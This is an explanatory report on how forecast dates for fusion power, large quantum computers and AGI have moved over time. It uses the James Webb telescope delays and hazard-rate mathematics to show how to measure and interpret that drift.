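# Constant and shrinking forecast horizons in fusion, quantum computing and AGI

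## The three technologies and what is being forecast

Fusion power, large quantum computers and artificial general intelligence (AGI) do not exist yet, and people have been predicting for decades when they will arrive. AGI means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though each source defines it differently. Fusion has the worst reputation of the three because of an old joke that it is 30 years away and always will be. The earliest printing Popik found (*Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*) is in *BusinessWeek* in 1990, where the physicist Robert Park attributed the line to "people" and added, "Except now, it seems to be 60 years away." Park was repeating something he had heard, so the joke is older than its first known printing. Its form comes from an even older saying that Brazil is the country of the future and always will be.

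Taken literally, the joke describes a forecast that slips by one year every year, but in other versions the wait changes. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) looked back on 60 years in plasma physics and recalled that the promised wait for a reactor had always grown with the age of the research programmes, from one decade when they were a decade old to two decades when they were two. In 2006 a contributor to a British newsgroup about sheds, whom Popik also quotes, described a shrinking wait. Fusion had been 40 years away three decades earlier, was then 25 years away, and would be about a fortnight away by the end of the 23rd century. Dated forecasts can show which of these three patterns fits.

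People who follow AI say that AGI forecasts behave differently. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, covers the forecasts of five groups: heads of AI companies, published AI researchers, users of the forecasting website Metaculus, and two sets of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting political events. It concluded that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, although the Metaculus dates had moved later again in the year before February 2026. The expected wait shortens as time passes even if the forecast date stays the same, so it is a stronger claim to say that the date itself has moved earlier.

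### Fusion

Fusion merges light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as the Sun does. Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that a kilogram of fusion fuel holds as much energy as six million kilograms of natural gas. In the Sun, gravity squeezes and heats the fuel. On Earth, engineers have to reach hundreds of millions of degrees by other means and hold the hot gas, called a plasma, together long enough for it to react. One approach is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets keep the plasma off the walls. Another is to fire lasers at a small fuel capsule so that it implodes.

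Fusion forecasts have focused on three main milestones: ignition, a demonstration plant and a commercial plant. Ignition is a fusion reaction that sustains its own heating. At the National Ignition Facility, a US government laser laboratory in California, it means in practice that the reaction releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the target. A demonstration plant is the first fusion plant to send electricity to the grid. A commercial plant has to do so as a business, which requires decades of generation with little downtime and cheap maintenance, according to Physics Today's *How long is the fuse on fusion*.

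Of the forecast milestones, only ignition has happened. On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF) produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, and in April 2025 it produced 8.6 from 2.08 (OKDIARIO, *California fires the world's largest energy laser at a target*). The second shot was still the record in November 2026, according to a Russian-language news report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026). It produced about four times the energy that reached the target, but that ratio excludes the electricity used to run the lasers, which far exceeds the fusion energy released. A laser power plant would also have to fire roughly 5 to 20 times a second.

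No machine yet combines strong fusion performance with the duration and repeatability that a power plant needs, according to *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) by Fusion for Energy, the EU's fusion agency. The two most relevant machines under construction are ITER and SPARC. ITER is a very large tokamak that an international consortium is building in France. Its builders lowered the seventh of nine core modules into place in late November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). SPARC is a smaller tokamak that the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts to show a net energy gain. In July 2026 the company's chief executive said SPARC was about 80% complete and gave no new completion date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*.

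Paz-Soldan attributes the joke to a lack of money. The energy crisis of the 1970s brought a surge of funding, budgets collapsed when prices fell in the late 1980s, and the programme then stagnated for some twenty years. On this account, "30 years" meant 30 years of properly funded work, little of which took place. The head of a fusion centre has an obvious interest in that explanation, but it is fair to ask of any old forecast whether its author assumed an effort that nobody went on to make.

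### Quantum computing

Ordinary computers work with bits, each 0 or 1, while quantum computers work with qubits, whose quantum states permit some calculations that ordinary computers cannot do in any reasonable time. Heat, vibration and other interference easily disrupt those states. To correct the resulting errors, engineers spread the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical ones, so that the failure of a single physical qubit does not destroy it. But Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* explains that every added qubit is also another place where an error can start.

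One milestone is therefore an error-corrected, or fault-tolerant, machine, which can run long calculations despite faulty parts. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a stricter version. According to IBM (2026), which is taking part, DARPA's programme tests whether anyone can, by 2033, build a fault-tolerant machine whose computational value exceeds its cost.

The other milestone is a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, in a practical time. RSA works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. For RSA-2048, the product has up to 617 digits. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could recover the primes efficiently.

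In late 2026, quantum hardware is small but improving. Quantinuum claims about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of error checking on its 98-qubit Helios machine, against 772 for Google's 105-qubit Willow chip in comparable tests, according to Live Science. The tests measured memory, which is easier than computing. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a team from IBM and the University of Chicago did run a computation, using 70 logical qubits and 2,415 two-qubit operations. The problem was chosen for its difficulty on ordinary computers rather than its usefulness.

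Breaking RSA-2048 requires far more computation. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), Craig Gidney of Google cites an earlier estimate of 3 billion Toffoli gates (a basic three-qubit operation) on a little over 6,000 logical qubits. Newer methods need as few as a little over 1,000 logical qubits, which is still many times 70.

### Artificial general intelligence

Current AGI forecasts are based mostly on large language models, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT. These neural networks are trained on enormous amounts of text and can converse, write code and work through problems. AGI would do most of what people do with their minds. That description is too loose to forecast, so most of the data come from forecasts of four more precise milestones.

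Two of the AI milestones being forecast come from surveys of published AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could take over every occupation. Respondents put full automation much later than HLMI, although the two sound nearly the same. 80,000 Hours finds this hard to understand, since occupations are "just bundles of tasks", and suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought hard about the questions.

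The other two come from Metaculus, which combines the forecasts of its users. The easier one, "weakly general AI", requires one system to pass a short list of tests. The harder one has four conditions, including robotic manipulation, and forecasters disagree about how to interpret some of the criteria. 80,000 Hours thinks the harder milestone is too strict in one respect, because robotics lags behind and an AI capable of remote office work might still fail. It also thinks the milestone is too lax, since it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so an AI might pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

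No machine in late 2026 does every task better and more cheaply than people, and none could take over every occupation. It is harder to say how far off such a machine is than it is for fusion or quantum computing. A physicist can compare joules out with joules in, and a cryptographer can compare 70 logical qubits with a thousand. AI has many test scores, but nobody knows which scores on which tests would amount to HLMI.

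### Forecast dates, horizons and medians

In February 1968 the physicist David Rose said that full-scale development of fusion could begin within five years, and that fusion might need another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints the prediction. Allowing the full five years, his estimate puts grid power between 1993 and 2003, with 1998 in the middle. The *forecast date* is the calendar year in which a forecaster expects the technology to arrive, here 1998. The *horizon* is the number of years from when the forecast is made to the forecast date, here 30. The joke uses the same number, and its first known printing came 22 years after Rose's forecast.

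Rose attached no probabilities to these years. Most forecasters now do, and their forecast date is usually the *median*, the year by which they give the technology a 50% chance of having arrived. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters as of February 2026 gave the harder AGI milestone a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. That makes the forecast date 2033 and the horizon about seven years. A 50% chance by 2033 means that arrival by then is as likely as arrival later or never. It is not a promise for 2033 or a claim that 2033 is the most likely year.

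The probability in such a forecast is spread unevenly over time, with a quarter falling within about three years, another quarter in the next four, and the remaining half over everything after 2033. An average would depend heavily on that long tail, and it would not be finite if the forecaster allowed any chance of "never". The median still exists as long as that chance is below one half.

Researchers may ask each person in a survey for the year by which they think the technology is 50% likely to arrive, then report the middle answer, which is a median of medians. Half the respondents gave earlier years, sometimes decades earlier.

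### Why the milestone has to stay the same

Three years after Rose, Richard Post, who led a fusion programme at the Livermore laboratory, gave a hopeful account of the field in *Fusion power* (Post, 1971). According to its introduction, the first applications might come in the 1980s. A chart in the article showed fusion widely available on a commercial scale by 1990, a horizon of 19 years, though with some hedging, according to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as quoted in OODA Loop's *Fusion forever the energy of tomorrow*. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) expects its first power plant, ARC, to put electricity on the grid in the early 2030s. Fusion for Energy reports that public and private demonstrators are targeted for the 2030s and early 2040s, but warns that many of these dates are the developers' own targets and have not been independently checked.

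So the forecast date for commercial power has slipped by four decades or more since Post's chart, while ignition was achieved in 2022. The record of fusion forecasts ends then if "fusion" means ignition, but is still open if it means commercial electricity. Combining the two would produce a trend that describes neither. This is easy to do with a plant like ARC, which its builders call commercial but which will also be the demonstration plant if it comes first.

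Even within one project, the size of a delay depends on the milestone. When ITER's management revised its schedule in 2024, the start of experiments moved nine years, from 2025 to 2034, as Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026) reports. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel that yields real fusion power, moved to 2039, only four years later than in the 2016 plan, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. The builders installed the sixth core module almost six months ahead of the new schedule, as World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) notes, but they were still years behind the old one.

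Quantum computing has a subtler version of the problem. The estimated size of a machine that could break RSA-2048 fell from 20 million qubits in 2019 to under one million in 2025, according to ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer*. In March 2026, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) put it at about 67,000 to 102,000 qubits made of single atoms. In October, a team led by the company Alice & Bob estimated 22,593 qubits and a running time of 3.14 days in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), with a qubit design that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error. The figures are not strictly comparable because each assumes different hardware and error rates, and nobody has built any of these machines.

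The milestone, breaking RSA-2048 in a practical time, stayed the same throughout. A forecaster could reasonably have predicted an earlier date because of better algorithms alone, with no new qubits. Those papers would have given no reason to change a forecast for "a machine with 20 million qubits".

Both quantum milestones are now forecast for around 2029. IBM expects its first fault-tolerant system that year, and Quantinuum (2026) plans one too. According to *Aaronson Warns* (Ivezic, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has warned that hardware experts expect a code-breaking machine around 2029. A fault-tolerant machine can still be much too small to break RSA-2048, so the companies' plans support the experts' date only if the planned machines are big enough.

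### Where the forecasts are on record

Statements in magazines, talks and books go back furthest, but they come from different people and often concern different milestones. Project schedules and company roadmaps come from the people building the machines, who have to revise a dated plan in public when they miss it. In repeated surveys, experts answer much the same questions every year or every few years. One set of surveys covers code-breaking computers, and the other covers HLMI and full automation. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus continuously update a forecast date for a milestone defined by written criteria. A few AGI forecasters publish a new date, with reasons, whenever they change their minds. Intermediate forecasts cover smaller steps along the way, and many have already come due, so anyone can check them against what happened.

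## How to measure the movement of a forecast date

A graph of forecasts can show whether a technology is getting nearer. The horizontal axis shows the date each forecast was made, and the vertical axis shows the predicted arrival date. David Rose's 1968 forecast of grid power from fusion goes at 1968 across and 1998 up. A diagonal line marks where the two dates are equal, which would mean the technology arrives on the day of the forecast. A point's height above this line is the forecast's horizon, which is 30 years in Rose's case.

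Next, fit a straight line to the points. The usual method is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. If *t* is the date of each forecast, *F* is its forecast date, and t̄ and F̄ are the averages of the two, the slope of that line is

s = Σ(t − t̄)(F − F̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

The *date slope*, s, is the number of years the forecast date F moves per calendar year. The horizon is F − t, where t is the year the forecast is made, so it changes by s − 1 years per calendar year. The table starts from a 2020 forecast of arrival in 2040 and gives the forecast made in 2030 under five slopes.

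| Date slope | Forecast date in 2030 | Horizon in 2030 | Change since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (above 1) | 2060 | 30 years | The date recedes and the wait grows |
| 1 | 2050 | 20 years | The date recedes and the wait stays the same |
| 0.5 (between 0 and 1) | 2045 | 15 years | The date recedes but the wait shrinks |
| 0 | 2040 | 10 years | The date stands still |
| −0.5 (below 0) | 2035 | 5 years | The date comes forward |

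In the old joke about fusion, the slope is exactly 1. Turchi remembered a reactor that was always as many years away as the programmes were old, which gives a slope of 2. The newsgroup contributor described a wait that fell from 40 years to 25 over three decades, which gives a slope of 0.5.

A date slope between 0 and 1 is easy to misread, because the horizon shrinks while the forecast date still recedes. Shutaro Takeda, who works for a Japanese fusion start-up and has reviewed 45 publications that forecast fusion, told Gizmodo that fusion was 28.3 years away twenty years ago and is 17.8 years away now. "So, there is progress!" he added. The wait shortened by 10.5 years over those 20 years, so the forecast date moved about 9.5 years later, a long delay for anyone who had planned around the original date. The date slope is roughly 0.5.

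Even an unbiased forecaster's date moves later while the technology has not arrived, so a positive slope does not prove that the forecasters were biased.

### Extending the line

The fitted line can be extended until it meets the diagonal, but the crossing is not necessarily a better forecast than the individual points. If the horizon is H years today and shrinks by 1 − s years every year, where s is the slope of the line, it reaches zero after H / (1 − s) years. With a horizon of 10 years, the crossing is 10 years away for a slope of 0, 20 years for a slope of 0.5, and 100 years for a slope of 0.9. At a slope of 1 or above, the lines never meet in the future. With a negative slope, the crossing comes before the current forecast date (after 5 years for a slope of −1), and in 2023 people extrapolated the Metaculus dates for AGI in this way.

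The method assumes that forecasters will keep making the same mistake at the same rate until the technology arrives. It is also very sensitive to errors in the slope when the slope is close to 1. Changing the slope from 0 to 0.1 hardly affects the estimated remaining wait, but changing it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the wait.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope, NASA's successor to Hubble, is a good test of the method because it has a long record of forecasts and eventually launched. In 2018, after two decades of delays, the xkcd web cartoon *JWST Delays* plotted the planned launch dates against the years in which NASA had set them. The fan site Explain xkcd lists the figures on its page about the cartoon.

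| Year of the plan | Planned launch |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 2007 |
| 1998 | 2007 |
| 1999 | 2007–2008 |
| 2000 | 2009 |
| 2002 | 2010 |
| 2003 | 2011 |
| 2005 | 2013 |
| 2006 | 2014 |
| 2008 | 2014 |
| 2010 | 2015–2016 |
| 2011 | 2018 |
| 2013 | 2018 |
| 2017 | 2019 |
| 2018 | 2020 |
| 2018 | 2021 |

Over 21 years, the planned launch moved back by 14 years, while the wait fell from ten years to three. Using midpoints for the two ranges, the least-squares slope is 0.66, and the line meets the diagonal, where the planned launch date equals the forecast date, at 2026.45. Since "2018" can mean any day in 2018, it is fairer to treat every year as its midpoint, which moves the crossing to December 2026. The cartoonist labelled it "Late 2026?" and wrote underneath, "Look, at least the slope is less than one."

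The James Webb Space Telescope launched on 25 December 2021, five years before the date predicted by extending a line fitted to its planned launch dates. The line accounted for about 97% of the variation in those planned dates, but this close fit did not make its prediction accurate.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. In 2018 the fitted line was 2.9 years above the diagonal. Dividing that gap by 1 − 0.66 gives about 8.4 years until launch. This estimate is right only if the launch date keeps slipping by two years for every three that pass, the whole time.

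The James Webb Space Telescope project changed twice. In 2011 NASA drew up a new plan with a launch in October 2018, and for years the telescope seemed to be on track, according to *NASA Evaluating JWST Independent Review Report*. The date did not slip again until September 2017, when engineers had trouble putting the parts together. After two further delays, NASA (2018) committed to 30 March 2021. This plan had more slack than the last. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit *James Webb Space Telescope* (2019), NASA allowed 5.5 months for redesigning a cover on the sunshield and further time for problems it had not yet found. The new plan had 9.6 months of reserve, while NASA's guidelines called for about 5, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021).

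By then the engineers also had a finite list of things left to assemble and test. They finished the last vibration and acoustic tests in October 2020 and the last practice unfolding of the sunshield that December. In July 2020 NASA moved the launch to October 2021, partly because of the pandemic, and GAO warned the following spring that faults in the European launch rocket would probably cause more delay. Even so, the launch came only nine months after the date NASA had set three and a half years earlier, a date slope of about 0.2.

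A separate line through the five points from 2011 onwards has a slope of 0.35 and, with years again read at their midpoints, crosses the diagonal in October 2021. That is very close to the actual launch date, but anyone who picks 2011 as the starting point today already knows when the telescope launched. In July 2018 a reader of Explain xkcd pointed out that the last three points had a slope greater than one. Extending that trend would have predicted that the telescope would never launch.

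The line does not have to be straight, either. A commenter on NASA Watch recalled that shortly before Hubble's launch, somebody at Berkeley had a similar plot on his office door. A straight line gave a launch much later than the advertised date, and a quadratic curve never reached zero years to launch. This is only an anecdote, but the newsgroup's fusion joke shows the same thing. A straight line through its two numbers reaches the diagonal in 2056, but in the joke, fusion is still two weeks away more than two centuries after that.

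Webb's delays shrank because its builders knew what work remained. Nobody knows this as well for commercial fusion, let alone AGI, so Webb's record is weak evidence that delays in those fields will shrink too. It is still a good reason not to trust a crossing date.

### Milestone trend charts

Project managers call the same plot a milestone trend chart. ECSS (2008), the European space standard for managing cost and schedule, describes a graph of milestone dates against the dates of successive schedule reports. A slope of zero means that the milestone is on plan, a positive slope that it is late and a negative slope that it is early. *Milestone Trend Analysis (MTA)*, from the business-software company SAP, presents a triangular version with time along both axes. Managers are supposed to act on a rising line, and the charts do not treat a slope of 1 as special. The difference between a slope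 of 0.5 and a slope of 1 matters much more for a technology that nobody has promised by a given day.

NASA's Goddard centre, which managed Webb, has tested how well a project's past performance predicts its next few months. *A Validation Study of the Performance Prediction Methodology of the Early Warning* (Pelayo, 2019) compared two methods on five space projects. Goddard's existing method took the rate at which a project had been completing its milestones, adjusted it for the trend of the past three months, and projected up to three months ahead. The other was a standard statistical time-series model, fitted to the first two thirds of each record and tested on the rest. The model's typical error was under 20% of the range of the observed values where work had gone to plan, but 41% and 47% for two projects that had gone through large changes. Neither method did well when managers suddenly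 replaced the whole plan. These were forecasts of backlogs and remaining costs rather than launch dates, and they covered only three months, whereas extending Webb's line to 2026 meant forecasting more than eight years ahead.

### Sources of false movement

A forecast date can also appear to move when no forecaster has changed their mind. The simplest reason is that different people answered the survey. If 40 of 100 experts surveyed in 2020 say 2035 and 60 say 2055, the median is 2055. If 60 of another 100 experts surveyed five years later say 2035 and 40 say 2055, the median moves to 2035, a date slope of −4, although every individual may hold the same view as before. The average moves only from 2047 to 2043. Researchers can address this by surveying the same people again, or at least by reporting separately on those who answered both times. However, few people answer twice, and those who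 do may not be typical.

A change in definition can make fusion seem to stay 30 years away, as in the joke, even when a forecaster's opinion hasn't changed. Suppose a physicist has always expected a demonstration plant in 2040 and a commercial plant in 2050. If she gives the first date in 2010 and the second in 2020, and a journalist records both as forecasts for "fusion", the date slope is exactly 1. Researchers should therefore track each milestone separately and keep the same wording when they repeat a survey. If the wording has to change, they can ask a random half of the respondents the old question and the other half the new one, to measure how much of the shift comes from the wording.

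The probability attached to a date is also part of the definition. A forecaster might give AGI a 50% chance by 2035 and an 80% chance by 2050. If the first date is quoted in 2020 and the second in 2025, the date slope is 3, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. This matters when comparing schedules with surveys, because a schedule date is often not a median. NASA normally wants a 70% chance of meeting a launch date before it sets one, according to Universe Today's *It Looks Like James Webb's Launch Date is Going to Slip to*.

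Old forecasts also get repeated, and the effect on the slope depends on whether people repeat the date or the number of years away. Suppose a report in 2010 forecasts fusion in 30 years, in 2040. If articles in 2015, 2020 and 2025 all repeat "2040", they add three points with a slope of 0, but if they repeat "30 years away", they add points at 2045, 2050 and 2055, with a slope of 1. Either way there has been only one forecast, so it should be plotted once, at 2010.

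In a short record, one or two points can determine the result. Five forecasts made from 2021 to 2025 that all name 2040 have a slope of 0, but adding a single forecast from 1985 that named 2000 raises the slope to 1.04. In a real case, a reader of Explain xkcd listed eight planned opening dates for Berlin's new airport, from the 2011 opening planned in 2006 to a 2022 opening planned in 2017. Those eight points have a slope of 0.94 and a crossing in 2056. Without the 2006 plan, the slope is 1.38 and there is no future crossing. Another reader objected that by December 2017 the plan was for October 2020, which is when the airport opened. Using 2020 instead of 2022 for that one point moves the crossing from 2056 to 2028. It therefore helps to refit the line with each point left out in turn and report how far the slope moves.

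A straight line also misdescribes a record that changes direction. If the forecast date recedes from 2030 to 2040 during the 2000s and returns to 2030 during the 2010s, the overall slope is 0, the same as for a date that never moved. In Takeda (2023), the expected wait for fusion grew from 1985 until the 2000s and then shrank, with the wait for a demonstration plant peaking at 29.2 years in 2006. AGI forecasts shortened sharply after 2020, so a line that starts decades earlier will have a different slope from one that starts in 2020. A piecewise fit handles such changes by using separate lines before and after the break. But with enough breaks it can match any record, so it is safer to choose the break from an outside event, such as NASA's new plan of 2011, and then check whether later forecasts stay near the new line.

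A median gives little information about the spread around it. When the middle half of the answers to a survey spans 40 years, chance alone can easily shift the median of 100 answers by five years from one survey to the next. A single forecaster's median can also stay the same while the rest of the forecast changes. Suppose that over five years someone moves their 25% date from 2035 to 2029 and their 75% date from 2060 to 2090, but keeps 2045 as the median. The date slope is 0 for the median, −1.2 for the early date and 6 for the late one. The forecaster has become much less certain, but a plot of medians would not show it. It is better to record the whole distribution, or at least several percentiles, and to fit a line to each percentile.

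Webb's planned launch date stayed at March 2021 in this way from June 2018 until July 2020. When NASA set the date, Tom Young, who chaired the project's independent review, put the chance of being ready by then at 80%, The Space Review reported. NASA had not yet done its full analysis of cost and schedule risk for the new plan. When it did, in October 2019, it estimated a 12% chance for March 2021 and a 70% chance for July 2021, according to GAO.

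## How an unbiased forecast moves while the technology has not arrived

Suppose a technology has a 1 in 30 chance of arriving every New Year's Day, starting in 2001. The average wait is 30 years, so in January 2000 a forecaster who knows the odds gives 2030 as the mean arrival date. A year later, one of two things has happened. Either the technology arrived in 2001, 29 years before the forecast date, or it did not, in which case the average wait is 30 years again and the forecast date moves to 2031. Weighting the two revisions by their chances gives

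(1/30 × −29) + (29/30 × 1) = 0

The forecaster is unbiased because the revisions cancel out over many such technologies. But until this one arrives, its forecast date moves a year later every year, as in the joke about fusion.

The same reasoning works for any odds. The *hazard rate*, h, is the chance per year that the technology arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. The *mean remaining time*, m, is the expected number of years still to wait, again given that it has not arrived. Over a short stretch of time, dt, the technology has a chance h·dt of arriving, and an arrival then would be m years earlier than the mean forecast date. If it does not arrive, the forecaster has to drop those early outcomes from the average. They made up a share h·dt of the probability and lay m years below the mean, so the mean of what is left rises by h·m·dt. Therefore

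date slope of the mean = h × m

Reliability engineers use the same relation for the life expectancy of components. *On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate* (Gupta and Bradley, 2008) gives it as m′ = hm − 1, where h is the failure rate, m is the expected remaining time in years, and m′ is the change in m per year. The forecast date is today's date plus m. Today's date advances by one year per year, which cancels the −1, so the forecast date moves later by hm years per year.

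Most published forecast dates are medians, which follow a slightly different rule. When an empty stretch of time removes h·dt from the probability before the median, the median has to move later until it has passed over h·dt/2 of probability, and the distance depends on how densely the probability lies there. The result is

date slope of the median = hazard rate now ÷ hazard rate at the forecast date

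So if a forecaster thinks the technology is less likely to arrive this year than in a typical year around the forecast date, their date slope should be between 0 and 1.

### Three patterns of waiting

The table compares three views of the odds. It gives the remaining wait, in years, after 10, 20 and 40 years without an arrival.

| View of the odds | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years | Date slope |
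|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate of 1/30 (mean wait) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Arrival equally likely at any time in a 60-year window (mean wait) | 25 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Chance of no arrival falls as 1/t (median wait) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 2 |

With a constant hazard rate, the expected remaining wait does not depend on how much time has already passed. A radioactive atom of promethium-145, for example, has about 25 years left on average, however long it has already lasted. At a hazard rate of 1/30 per year, the mean remaining wait stays at 30 years and the median stays at 30 × ln 2, or about 21 years.

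Now suppose that arrival is equally likely at any time between 2000 and 2060. In 2000 the mean arrival date is 2030. If the technology has not arrived by 2020, the mean date becomes 2040, so 20 years of waiting have moved it by 10 years. Takeda's two figures for fusion change at about this rate. After t years without arrival, the hazard rate is 1/(60 − t) and the mean remaining time is (60 − t)/2, so their product is always one half. If the technology still has not arrived by 2060, the assumed window was wrong.

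In the last row, the chance that the technology is still missing after t years is proportional to 1/t, so it halves whenever t doubles. A technology that is still missing after 10 years has a 50% chance of arriving by year 20, and one that is missing after 20 years has a 50% chance of arriving by year 40. The median remaining time always equals the time already spent. (The mean is infinite because the tail is so long, so only the rule for medians applies. The hazard rate is 1/t now and 1/2t at the forecast date, which gives a slope of 2.)

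This matches the fusion briefings that Turchi remembered, in which the predicted wait always equalled the age of the programmes. He called it a "self-similar problem", with no time scale except the elapsed time. A forecaster with no optimism could have given the same dates, although Turchi suspected that optimism was behind them. He thinks it can influence predictions about an immature technology more than hard facts do.

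### What a failed year teaches

Odds that fall as 1/t arise naturally when nobody knows the hazard rate. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, an event that has not happened in N trials has a 1/(N + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) applies this rule to AGI, with each year as a trial. Counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which many people treat as the start of AI research, there had been 65 failed years by 2021, so the chance for 2022 is 1/67, or about 1.5%.

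Multiplying the yearly chances of failure together gives a chance of 1/(N + 1) for N failures in a row. After 65 failed years the median wait is therefore 66 years, and each further failed year moves the forecast date two years later (a date slope of 2). The date recedes faster than it would if the forecaster knew the hazard rate, because each failed year is evidence that the technology is hard.

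But Laplace's rule is far too confident at the start. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Tom Davidson tried to fix this in his 2021 report on "semi-informative priors", which Epoch AI explains. A prior is the probability someone assigns before seeing the evidence. Davidson's priors are semi-informative because he uses a little outside knowledge, such as how long other ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures took.

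He chooses a chance of success on the first trial and a number of "virtual successes". The more virtual successes he chooses, the less each failure lowers that chance. If the first-trial chance is 1/100, then after 100 failures it falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. The slope of the median forecast date is eventually about 2 with one virtual success and about 1.07 with ten. If the forecaster is completely sure of the hazard rate, the slope is again 1.

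Davidson also tried defining trials by inputs instead of years, counting either each 1% increase in total research effort or each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. Failures then accumulate faster when the field is growing. The same idea would partly excuse the fusion forecasts. If "30 years" meant 30 years of proper funding, as Paz-Soldan argues, a year with little money was only a fraction of a trial.

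Davidson combined the three definitions to reach a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. This estimate should not carry much weight now, because the method assumes the same chance of success in every trial and leaves out any evidence of how close AI already is to AGI, which Davidson lists among its weaknesses. The method accounts only for the years that have passed without AGI, so a forecaster has to add all other evidence separately.

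### Why an earlier date needs news

Neither h nor m can be negative, so their product can't be either. Waiting without an arrival can therefore make the forecast date later or leave it unchanged, but never make it earlier. This is true of every percentile as well as the mean. An earlier date must come from something else, such as news about the technology, different people answering or a new definition. The AGI dates that moved earlier after 2020 need an explanation of this kind.

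The change in the date also understates how much good news there was. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 assumed a constant hazard rate of 1/30, which gave a mean date of 2050. Without news, the mean date would have moved to 2055 by 2025. If the forecaster says 2040 instead, the news has brought the date forward by 15 years, not 10, and the hazard rate has doubled to 1/15. Even an unchanged date of 2050 would reflect five years' worth of good news.

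Forecasters can misjudge news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones. A year without an arrival is usually a weak signal, while a real breakthrough is a strong one. If technology forecasters make the same mistake, they will push their dates back too far in quiet years and bring them forward too little after a breakthrough. So a date that moves earlier could still be too late, or it could have moved too far in response to a string of minor results.

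### Probabilities that fall without drifting

A forecaster can give the probability that the technology will arrive by a fixed year, instead of a date. If the forecaster is unbiased, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities they might give tomorrow. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. A forecaster who expects to raise their probability next year should therefore raise it now.

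This seems to conflict with a date that predictably recedes, but it doesn't. Take 1,000 technologies, each with a constant hazard rate of 1/30. At the start, each has a 63% chance of arriving by year 30. About 283 arrive in the first ten years, and their probability goes to 100%. The other 717 have only 20 years left, so their probability falls to 49%. The average over all 1,000 is

0.283 × 100% + 0.717 × 49% ≈ 63%

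which is where it began. After 20 empty years the probability is down to 28%. The fall is entirely predictable for someone who already knows that the technology won't arrive in those years, but the forecaster did not know that.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives an example of the opposite case, in which a belief rises while nothing happens. A politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. In a version with three periods, an observer starts with a 1/8 chance of a win, which rises to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1 if he makes no gaffe. In most cases he does make a gaffe and the belief drops to zero, so the average over all outcomes stays at 1/8 throughout.

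### Testing whether revisions are predictable

The economist William Nordhaus turned this idea into a test. Many studies of forecasting look at a rolling series, such as inflation a year ahead, where each forecast is for a different date. Nordhaus looked at successive forecasts of the same event. In an efficient forecast, past revisions should not help to predict the next one. If they do, the forecaster has been taking in old news in instalments. In practice, researchers fit

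this revision = α + β × previous revision

and check whether α and β are both zero. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions correlated positively in 50 of his 51 tests, so an upward revision tended to follow another upward revision.

Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, show why the test works. The error in today's forecast equals the sum of all the revisions still to come, because the last revision brings the forecast to the true value. If the error is unpredictable at every stage, so is each revision. A good series of forecasts therefore follows a spiky path to the outcome, and a smooth path suggests that the revisions were predictable.

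Bakhshi and colleagues studied fund managers' forecasts of British inflation in seven different Decembers, with about 23 monthly forecasts for each. In six of the seven cases, the forecasts were systematically higher than the outcome. The researchers point out that no single case can refute rationality, because one shock just before the outcome can make every earlier forecast wrong in the same direction. Testing rationality therefore requires averaging over many events. They found an upward bias across the seven cases, but no clear evidence that forecasters had used information inefficiently.

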